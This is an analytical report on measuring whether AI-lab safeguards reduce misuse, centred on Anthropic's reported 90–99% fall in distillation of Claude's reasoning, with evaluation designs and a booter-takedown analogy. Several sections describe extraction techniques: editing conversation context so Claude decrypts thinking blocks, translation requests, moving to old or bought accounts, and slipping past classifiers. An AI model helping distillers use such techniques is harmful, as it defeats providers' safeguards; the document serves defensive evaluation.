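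Collier and colleagues suggest that Kopp and colleagues found a smaller effect because they ignored the season. Collier and colleagues' own estimates imply that this explains only part of the difference. If January is the baseline for the monthly terms, the season and the trend together would have raised attacks by about 7% between the 30-day periods and 11% between the 40-day ones. A 32% cut would then still have appeared as a fall of at least 25%, which should have been visible.

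A more likely reason is that the two teams counted different attacks. Kopp and colleagues counted only victims of large attacks that used NTP, the system that keeps computers' clocks correct. Collier and colleagues found that the drop was mostly in attacks using LDAP, a system for looking up entries in directories.

### Christmas with and without a takedown

Police carried out a larger operation in December 2022, seizing 49 domains, and seized 13 more in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, a later study by some of the same Cambridge researchers, used four sets of weekly data from July 2021 to June 2023. They also estimated the change at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Converted to percentages, their estimates are:

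| Source of data | Christmas 2021, no takedown | December 2022, takedown |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy machines | −37% | −39% |
| AmpPot decoy machines | +24% (not significant) | −43% |
| Netscout, a security company (UDP attacks) | −18% | −16% |
| Booters' own totals | −9% (not significant) | −13% |

In three of the four rows, attacks fell by about as much at a Christmas without a takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore describe the measured fall as an upper bound on the takedown's effect, because other causes may have contributed. It is also uncertain whether attacks usually rise or fall around Christmas. Police choose December for takedowns because they expect more attacks during the holidays, but the researchers note that falls around Christmas are common.

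Netscout's data provide some evidence that the takedown had an effect. Booters rely heavily on UDP, a way of sending data that makes it easy to disguise the sender. At Christmas 2021, attacks using UDP and the main alternative, TCP, both fell, with TCP attacks down 20%. After the 2022 takedown, UDP attacks fell again, but the estimated change in TCP attacks was only 1%. This suggests that the takedown caused the 2022 fall, although booters sell some TCP attacks too.

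The effect lasted about six weeks at most, and the May 2023 seizures had no clear effect in any of the four sources. Even so, *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that short disruptions are worthwhile during school holidays and at Christmas, when attacks are more frequent.

### Checks for AI labs

Estimating seasonal effects requires, at a minimum, several years of data. The 2025 study covered only two Christmases, and its model had a separate term for each, so there was no ordinary Christmas to compare them with. The two sets of decoy machines, Hopscotch and AmpPot, also produced very different seasonal estimates. For one of the monthly terms, Hopscotch's estimate was 39% below the baseline month and AmpPot's was about four times the baseline, although both recorded the same type of attack over the same two years. Terms like these probably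 included the effects of one-off events as well as seasons.

AI labs would have the same difficulty with a short record. With 24 monthly counts, a regression with a starting level, a trend, eleven monthly terms, a step and a change of slope has 15 terms to estimate before any market terms are added. Weekly counts would provide more data points, but two years still contain only two Decembers. Adding earlier years may not help much, since the trend from three AI models ago may be a poor guide to the present one.

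The second check is to compare the targeted misuse with a series that the safeguard should not affect. If a lab introduces a filter for questions about weapons, requests for help with fraud should continue as before. If both fall by 30%, the cause is probably the market, the season or a new law. The comparison series should also track a kind of misuse that displaced attackers are unlikely to switch to.

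Evaluators should also add release dates to the statistical model, including those of rival labs, since a better AI model elsewhere may draw distillers away. Release dates and most price changes are public. Evaluators should choose which of them to include before looking at the incidents, so that they can't keep adding releases until the safeguard appears to work. They also need some releases without a new safeguard, to separate the effect of a release from the effect of a safeguard.

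A lab can sometimes learn more by withdrawing a measure, as the end of the British adverts showed. It could pause a limit on how fast customers can send requests, though switching off a weapons filter would be reckless. If distillation rose while the limit was paused and fell again afterwards, a season or a model release would be unlikely to explain both changes.

The follow-up has to be long enough for attackers to respond. If a safeguard cuts incidents by 39% for six weeks and then stops working, a six-week study will show a 39% cut, but the average cut over six months is 9% (0.39 × 6 ÷ 26). For distillation, the follow-up should include at least one more model release, when distillers have the strongest reason to look for ways around the safeguard.

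## One reported fall examined: Anthropic and distillation

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had cut the amount of data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to new safeguards and describes the evidence as "early". The claim rests on a before-and-after comparison at one company with no comparison group, so detection, timing, displacement and the market could all distort it. But a tenfold fall is large, and an evaluator can work out how big each distortion would have to be to produce a fall that size.

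### What Anthropic counted

The figure covers only reasoning tokens, although the announcement refers to "data". *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". These tokens make up the steps Claude writes before it answers, and distillers prize them as training data.

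Distillers can also learn from Claude without its reasoning. According to TechInformed, DeepSeek's earlier campaign had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, providing feedback for training another model. A grade may take only a few tokens. In February, Anthropic also described labs collecting finished answers or having Claude write tens of thousands of practice tasks. A distiller who switched from reasoning to grades or tasks could keep learning from Claude while the reported number fell to zero.

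Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that the figure is Anthropic's estimate of extraction on its own platform, and that no outsider has measured it. The Reuters report does not give the dates of the "before" period or the totals behind the ratio.

### The new measures

Claude's interface returns its reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which a customer's program sends back with each new message so that Claude has the full context. Distillers found a way to read this reasoning. Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the part of the conversation that came before a block and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The interface now returns an error unless each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. A developer with a legitimate reason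 to edit the conversation can have the block removed, and Claude then replies without seeing it.

On some models, Anthropic also lets only the account that created a block, or a linked account, read it, so distillers can't easily move transcripts to a new account after a ban. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that older Claude models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the newer models' reasoning.

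A two-stage classifier looks for other tricks, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic puts its false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it wrongly flags, below 0.1%. If distillers sent one request in 1,000 (an invented figure) and the classifier caught them all, up to about half of the requests it blocked could still be legitimate. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for some blocked requests, so a customer may pay for a request that was wrongly blocked.

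The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, which it links through signs such as payment methods and similar wording. The classifier's false positive rate doesn't show how many of those bans were correct. Anthropic says it often acted within two hours of a campaign's start. At the rate of DeepSeek's July campaign, about 860,000 exchanges a day, a distiller would get about 72,000 in two hours. It would need 17 such runs to collect a tenth of the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to that campaign. A reseller with many accounts might manage that, so bans alone may not have produced a tenfold fall.

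### Undetected extraction

Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose, using invented figures, that distillers took 100 units of reasoning before the new measures and Anthropic saw 80 of them. After a tenfold fall, it sees 8. For the total to have stayed at 100, distillers would have had to increase their undetected extraction from 20 units to 92.

Even with much less evasion, the true fall would be smaller than the reported one. If hidden extraction stayed at 20, the total would be 28, a fall of 72%. If it doubled to 40, the total would be 48, a fall of about half.

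The check on edited conversations is the best reason to think that hidden extraction fell too, because it blocks the technique for every account it covers, whether or not Anthropic suspects the user. The classifiers are less reassuring. If Anthropic uses them both to block extraction and to count it, any extraction that gets past them is neither blocked nor counted. Radar Digital reports that the company has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the full set of measures, but it may have faced one without noticing.

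### Timing

The restriction on editing began on 31 August, six weeks before the announcement, and the charges began on 24 September, 18 days before it. An "after" period that covers all the measures is therefore very short. The police takedown of booters in December 2022 also reduced attacks, but only for about six weeks.

Part of the fall could have happened because distillers finished their own training runs. Anthropic's figures for the summer allow a rough estimate of how many campaigns would have had to end. If Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu had all been active at once at their average daily rates, they would have made just under 3 million exchanges a day. If only Alibaba had stopped, the total would have fallen by 56%, to about 1.3 million. For a tenfold fall, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu would all have had to stop, leaving Moonshot's 250,000.

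One of the three companies, Zhipu, may well have stopped. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had released by the time of the announcement. All three companies are less likely to have finished in the same few weeks. The calculation also assumes that each exchange yielded the same amount of reasoning, which is doubtful.

Counts of blocked attempts would be better evidence that the safeguards caused the fall, because Anthropic would have had little to block if distillers had finished their work. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. If most of that traffic arrived in September and October, distillers were still trying and the safeguards were stopping them. Weekly totals of successful and blocked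 attempts would show whether this happened, and Anthropic could publish them without explaining how its filters work.

### Model releases in September

Anthropic released new models in September, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. New models usually attract distillers, so these releases would tend to hide a fall in extraction. A better model from a rival could draw distillers away. In the largest switch Anthropic has described, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. If a rival's release drew away half of all extraction, it would take more than three such losses in a row to reduce extraction to a tenth of its original level (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125).

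A model release could also have inflated the "before" figure. If interest in the new model had doubled extraction during the baseline months, the true fall would be fivefold, or 80%. Because Anthropic counts tokens, the number would also fall if newer models wrote shorter reasoning, although the reasoning would have to be a tenth as long to explain the whole fall.

The restriction on editing applied to new accounts using Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. An interrupted time series for either model would have no unrestricted period as a baseline, so the comparison has to be between accounts.

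### The joint advisory

The warning that three US security agencies issued in September may have led cloud companies to close some routes, or the Chinese developers it named to be more careful. Nobody has measured its effect. The closest comparison is police action against booters, where the largest falls were around 40%. The warning involved no arrests or seizures, so 40% is a generous guess at its effect. Even with a 40% fall, 60 of every 100 units would remain, and the safeguards would have had to cut those 60 to 10, a reduction of 83%.

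The advisory covered GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. If it caused the fall, distillers should have taken less from all four in the same weeks. If they took more from the other three, displacement is the more likely explanation.

### Displacement and purchased logs

If distillers moved to other providers, Anthropic's figure would still be correct, because they would be taking less from Claude, but the move could cancel the public benefit. This explanation also requires a smaller change than any of the others. Suppose distillers had been taking 100 units from each of four providers, including Anthropic. If Claude's total fell to 10 and the other 90 units were spread evenly across the other three providers, each of their totals would rise by 30%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary growth.

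Distillers probably had an alternative to Anthropic's models, since attackers got past GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards in more than half of their attempts in OpenAI's test. KultureGeek also warns that distillers could turn to a less vigilant intermediary.

Conversation logs bought from resellers are a weaker substitute, because the reasoning in them would still be encrypted. A reseller could try to open the encrypted blocks through the accounts that created them, but it would then face the same checks as any other distiller. It would also need a large volume of logs. With 100,000 customers, it would have to sell 90 conversations from each to replace 9 million of 10 million lost exchanges.

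### Which parts of the claim survive

None of these explanations is likely to account for a tenfold fall alone, but several together could account for much of it. The table combines three of them, using values that favour the sceptic. The halved detection rate is an invented figure.

| Explanation | Share of the recorded harvest left |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's campaign had ended | 0.44 |
| The advisory worked as well as the most effective police actions | 0.60 |
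| Anthropic detected half as large a share of extraction as before | 0.50 |
| All three together | 0.44 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.13 |

A tenfold fall leaves 0.10 of the harvest, so the safeguards would account only for the step from 0.13 to 0.10, a cut of about a quarter. A hundredfold fall leaves 0.01, and the safeguards would still have cut extraction by about 92%. A sceptic can therefore explain away most of the fall at the lower end of Anthropic's range, but not at the upper end.

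It is very unlikely that all three happened at once and at full size. Distillers therefore probably get much less of Claude's reasoning from Anthropic's platform now than they did in the summer, and the safeguards probably caused a large part of the change. The support page describes exactly how one common technique worked and why it no longer does, which is better evidence of a cause than the timing.

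Broader versions of the claim have weaker support. The summary of Anthropic's post refers to cutting "the rate of distillation by more than 90%", but the company measured only reasoning tokens, not finished answers, grades or practice tasks. The figure also doesn't show that distillers take less from American labs overall. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments asked for measures against distillation, so even a solid result would be evidence for these safeguards rather than for voluntary codes.

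### Comparing new and old accounts

Anthropic's rollout offers a better test than its headline figure because, on four models, the restriction on editing covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. It covers every account on two later models.

| Model | New accounts | Old accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Restricted | Not restricted |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Restricted | Restricted |

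Comparing new accounts with old ones on the same model would be misleading, because Anthropic restricted new accounts first after finding the highest concentration of abuse there. New accounts also have no record from before the restriction. An evaluator can instead use an earlier model, Opus 5, to estimate how much more distillers extract through new accounts than through old ones when neither is restricted. Opus 5 is a good comparison for Opus 5.5 because the two-stage classifier covers both.

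In an invented example, distillers extract these amounts of reasoning in a week, in millions of tokens:

| | New accounts | Old accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no restriction | 400 | 100 |
| Opus 5.5, new accounts restricted | 80 | 200 |

relative effect = (80 ÷ 400) ÷ (200 ÷ 100) = 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1

Old accounts extracted twice as many tokens from Opus 5.5 as from Opus 5. At the same ratio, new accounts would have extracted 800 million tokens from Opus 5.5 without the restriction. They extracted 80 million, a fall of 90%. Comparing new accounts directly with old accounts on Opus 5.5 (80 million against 200 million) would have shown a fall of only 60%.

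Distillers could spoil this comparison by using old accounts, which they might buy from resellers, steal, or have opened before the cut-off. Suppose that half of the 720 million tokens that the restriction blocked moved to old accounts, raising their total from 200 million to 560 million:

relative effect = (80 ÷ 400) ÷ (560 ÷ 100) = 0.2 ÷ 5.6 = 0.04

Movement between accounts raises the estimated fall from 90% to 96%, although it makes the restriction less useful. Without the restriction, total extraction from Opus 5.5 would have been 1,000 million tokens. With it, the total falls by 72% to 280 million if there is no movement between accounts, but by only 36% to 640 million if there is. An evaluator should therefore always report the total alongside the comparison.

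Some signs of switching are easy to look for, such as old accounts that wake up after months of silence, or a rush of new ones in the last days of August. The later models provide a further check, because there the roles are reversed. Old accounts are free to edit on Fable 5.1 but not on Fable 5.2, while new accounts face the restriction on both:

relative effect = (old accounts on 5.2 ÷ old accounts on 5.1) ÷ (new accounts on 5.2 ÷ new accounts on 5.1)

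A distiller can't escape the restriction on Fable 5.2 by using an old account, but it could still stay on Fable 5.1. That would make the restriction look more effective than it is, so the evaluator needs to measure total distillation across both models.

Neither comparison tests the whole claim of 90 to 99%. Both isolate the effect of the restriction on editing, because the classifiers and bans apply to old accounts too. If those other measures already stop most extraction, the restriction may add little.

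### Drawing lots for enforcement

Anthropic could remove the differences between the groups by assigning the stricter measures at random. It would have to randomize clusters of accounts that seem to share an operator, because a distiller who lost one account would send the requests through another in the same cluster. Investigators could pair clusters of similar size, then toss a coin in each pair to decide which gets the measures now and which gets them a few days later.

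Detecting a large effect would not take many clusters. If the measures did nothing, the restricted cluster in each pair would have an even chance of showing less extraction than the other, and the probability of it doing so in all of five pairs would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. One company can therefore run a test that is not possible by comparing the few labs that sign a code.

Extraction would continue during the delay. A campaign the size of DeepSeek's would make about 2.6 million exchanges in three days and 24 million in four weeks, so the delay has to be short. Ethics also limits the delay, because Anthropic would knowingly let suspected distillers continue. The company says Zhipu took cyber capabilities from leading American models to build GLM-5.3, so others could be harmed. Anthropic should not delay action against a cluster with a clear link to weapons or hacking. Drawing lots is easiest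 to justify where investigators can't deal with every cluster at once, since some would have to wait anyway.

Anthropic could also randomise the threshold at which its classifier blocks a request. It would still block the clearest cases, but only a random half of the borderline ones. It could then compare the clusters' later behaviour to see whether a stricter threshold stops distillers or only teaches them to rephrase. The stricter threshold would also wrongly block more requests from honest customers. If it raised false positives from 0.1% to 0.3% and applied to 500,000 of a million legitimate requests, it would block 1,000 more of them. At a minimum, Anthropic should not charge for requests it blocks as part of an experiment.

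### Fixing the analysis in advance

An evaluator who sees the results first can choose the baseline that makes them look best. Suppose Anthropic could pick from three baseline periods, three measures of extraction and two sets of models, giving 18 possible analyses. If the safeguards did nothing and each analysis had an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a fall, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The analyses would share much of their data, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

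Researchers avoid this by preregistering, which means recording the measure, dates and calculations before they see the data. A lab would also have to list the model releases it will adjust for and the amount of extraction at which it will stop a trial.

Publishing the trial plan in advance would reveal to distillers when to behave well and which accounts Anthropic was watching. The company could instead give a sealed copy to an outside body, or publish a hash of it, and release the text with the results. Ethically, the plan must not delay an urgent fix. If distillers found a new technique halfway through the trial, Anthropic should block it everywhere and report that the trial ended early.

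### Outside evaluators with access to the data

Outside evaluators could pose as distillers to measure directly how much extraction Anthropic misses. Suppose they extracted 10 million reasoning tokens using a range of techniques, and Anthropic's systems counted 4 million. The detection rate would be 40%, and repeating the exercise would show whether it had changed. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic already had outside teams test its filters, so this would extend existing work from finding weaknesses to checking Anthropic's count.

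Evaluators could also read a sample of the traffic that the classifiers let through. If they found no extraction in 3,000 random conversations, the rule of three would put the true share below about 0.1%. But in a hypothetical 100 million conversations, that could still leave up to about 100,000 that involved extraction, so evaluators would have to concentrate on suspicious clusters.

Evaluators who read the traffic would be reading customers' private conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. They could work on Anthropic's machines, see the conversations with names removed, and take away only totals. They could not examine conversations under zero data retention agreements. The work would take months of skilled labour, and if Anthropic paid for it, the contract would need to let the evaluators publish an unwelcome result.

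### Pooling data across labs

Displacement and the advisory affect several companies, so one lab's records aren't enough to answer either question. The labs have begun to compare observations. TechInformed reports that industry partners had seen some of February's distillers on their own platforms. In a fuller exchange, the labs would give each suspected operator a common label and record how much reasoning it extracted from each lab every week.

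In the example of four providers that each lose 100 units, Anthropic's own records would show a 90% fall. The pooled total would stay at 400 if all 90 units moved to the other providers, and would fall by 22.5%, to 310, if none did.

The labs would first have to agree on what counts as extraction, and each would risk revealing that its defences were the weakest. A neutral body could collect the records and publish only the total, but it would need clear antitrust guidance. If one lab wrongly labelled an honest developer a distiller, four providers might cut that developer off at once. The pooled records should therefore be used to measure extraction, and each lab should ban an account only on its own evidence.
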